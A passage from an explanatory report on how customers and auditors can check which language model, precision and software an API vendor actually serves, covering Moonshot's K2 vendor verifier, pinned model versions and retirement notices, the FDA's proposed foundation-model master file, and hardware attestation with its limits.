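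*API-TAIL* treats 8-bit weights as an honest choice, so a service can pass its test while running the kind of copy that the hospital's nurses rejected. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested for reduced precision directly and found that the chance of detecting it depends on the prompt and the model. By the paper's formula, if a share ε of requests goes to the substitute and a share q of its replies reveals the substitution, a tester needs about ln(1/δ)/(εq) requests to keep the chance of seeing no such reply below δ. With ε at 10%, q at 20% and δ at 5%, that is 150 requests. If q is only 2%, it is 1,500. Two identical setups also appeared to differ on up to 3% of requests, so one suspicious reply is not proof of a substitution.

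### Moonshot's vendor verifier

Some developers of open-weight models now test the companies that host them. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, wrote in *K2 Vendor Verifier* that it had found significant differences in tool calling between vendors, and that customers comparing speed and price could overlook them.

EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes a test that sends a fixed set of conversations to a vendor and compares the replies with those of Moonshot's own service. One measure, the F1 score, shows how closely the two services agree on which prompts lead to a tool call. If Moonshot's service calls a tool on 500 prompts and the vendor's on 450, with 400 in common, F1 is 2 × 400/(500 + 450), or 0.84. The other measure is the share of tool calls whose contents fit the format that the tool requires.

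Moonshot ran its November 2025 test at a temperature of 1, where a model can make different choices on the same input. Moonshot's own service would probably score an F1 below 1 against itself, so a vendor's F1 means little without a repeat run of the official service for comparison. Moonshot also competes with the vendors it tests, although anyone can rerun the published tool.

The causes were often mundane. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that Moonshot traced many early complaints to wrong decoding settings and set fixed values for temperature and top-p on its own service. Moonshot then still found widespread differences between its service and others'. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, by an engineer who ran the tool on the vLLM runtime, advises using copies of Kimi K2 with a chat template newer than a particular update. A host that had downloaded the model earlier could have had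 the right weights but served a model that made worse tool calls.

The verifier's newer version first checks that a vendor enforces the decoding settings, then runs tests for particular faults. One test uses long mathematical answers to reveal cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before release. A test with a published schedule or prompt set can catch mistakes, but a dishonest vendor could recognize it.

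### Pinned versions and retirement

A customer can pin a model version instead of trying to detect changes. This usually means requesting a dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The log-probability study by Chauvin and colleagues found no change in that version between June and December 2025.

When a vendor pins a model, it promises to keep the model the same, but usually not the precision, runtime or chips. All three of Anthropic's faults in 2025 occurred under unchanged model names. A company that needs a broader commitment has to negotiate one, such as a duty to announce changes in precision or hardware. Vendors can reasonably object to freezing everything, because they sometimes change a model or its filters to block a newly discovered jailbreak, and a frozen version would remain vulnerable to it.

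Pinned versions also expire. Anthropic's published policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI lists shutdown dates and suggested replacements, but its notice has varied: about three months for the preview of GPT-4.5, which shut down in July 2025, and a year for an older version of GPT-4 with a longer input limit. Vendors can revise these policies, so a customer that depends on a certain notice period should have it written into the contract.

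Sixty days' notice may be too short for a regulated product. If the triage company needed a 510(k) for the replacement model, it could lose the old model before the FDA answered, even if it filed on the first day, because the FDA's target is 90 days. The company has to start testing likely successors when they appear, before any retirement notice. It should also store the old model's answer to every test case. After retirement, it can no longer run its validated build on new cases, so it loses the fixed baseline that protects it against a series of small declines in performance.

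Once a vendor retires a model, it can reject requests for that model or redirect them to another. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model twice the size. Chauvin and colleagues detected the switch in their study of border inputs, and Together AI's public changelog confirmed it. For a shopping assistant, a redirect may be better than an error. The triage company should insist on an error, because its nurses can manage without suggestions but can't tell when a different model is making them.

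### The FDA's proposed master file

The FDA's discussion paper proposes a voluntary, confidential Foundation Model Device Master File, which could partly replace private contracts. Device makers could cite the file in their own submissions with the developer's permission. According to Hall Render, it could include commitments about updates, known failure modes, results for subgroups of patients and the availability of audit logs.

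This approach is modeled on the drug industry. In Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares the file to one from a gel capsule manufacturer, which may not want to share its recipe with drug makers but can show it to the FDA.

Model developers have much less reason to file than capsule makers do. A capsule maker sells to drug companies and would lose customers if it refused. A foundation model developer earns its money elsewhere, and MedTech Dive found no regulated use of generative AI in any device on the market. To gain a few medical customers, the developer would have to give a regulator a list of its model's failures and make written commitments that slow down its engineers. A developer that wants hospital business might still file, because one file could cover many device makers and spare it repeated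 questions, but that incentive will stay weak until more devices use generative AI.

A file also might not help the triage company much. Its contents are confidential, so the company might not know what the developer had promised. A promise to the FDA to announce updates would be useful only if the developer also had to tell device makers early enough for them to test. Device makers would still need a contract under the proposal, and a small one has little power to negotiate with a large developer.

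### What an outside auditor can verify

Without the vendor's help, an auditor can do roughly what a careful customer can. For an open-weight model, the auditor can compare the service with a trusted copy and detect a complete substitution with some confidence. Detecting partial substitution or reduced precision is less certain. For a closed model, nobody outside the vendor has a copy to compare with, so the auditor can only show that the service changed between two dates.

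*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognize unusual test prompts and send them to the genuine model. An endless stream of requests containing only the letter "x" would be easy to spot. Auditors can make tests harder to spot by hiding them among ordinary questions from ordinary accounts. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that log probabilities, where available, give stronger evidence than text, so a contract requiring vendors to provide them would help.

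With the vendor's cooperation, an auditor can visit, hash the files and read the deployment logs. That establishes what the inspected servers ran on the day, if the logs are honest. *Hardware attestation* could extend this to every day. Recent server processors from Intel and AMD, and NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs since the H100, have protected modes that support it. It works in four steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and certifies the matching public key.
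2. As the server starts, the hardware records hashes of the firmware and software that it loads.
3. The auditor sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hashes.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hashes against the approved values.

The random number prevents the vendor from replaying an old answer. The hardware doesn't automatically record the model, so the approved software has to hash the weights and settings as it loads them and add the results to the report. A signed download verifies the files on disk, and attestation then verifies that the running program loaded them.

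Attestation has to cover the connection as well. A vendor could attest one server and answer customers from another, unless each customer's encrypted connection ends inside the attested machine. Apple takes a similar approach with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests from its devices. It publishes the software they run, and a device sends its request only to servers that can prove they run a published version.

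Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show whether it gives good advice. A faulty runtime update would pass as soon as somebody added its hash to the approved list. Attestation also depends on the chip's keys staying secret, although the vendor being audited has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from server processors using inexpensive equipment attached to the memory. With such a key, a vendor could pass off an ordinary server as a protected one. A large cloud company would risk a great deal by doing this, so attestation is still much better evidence than a vendor's statement.

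A mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular reply would remove the need to trust the hardware. The log-probability study cites a system that takes several minutes to produce such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. The hospital's model is five times that size, so a proof would probably take much longer than the ten seconds its nurses wait for a reply.
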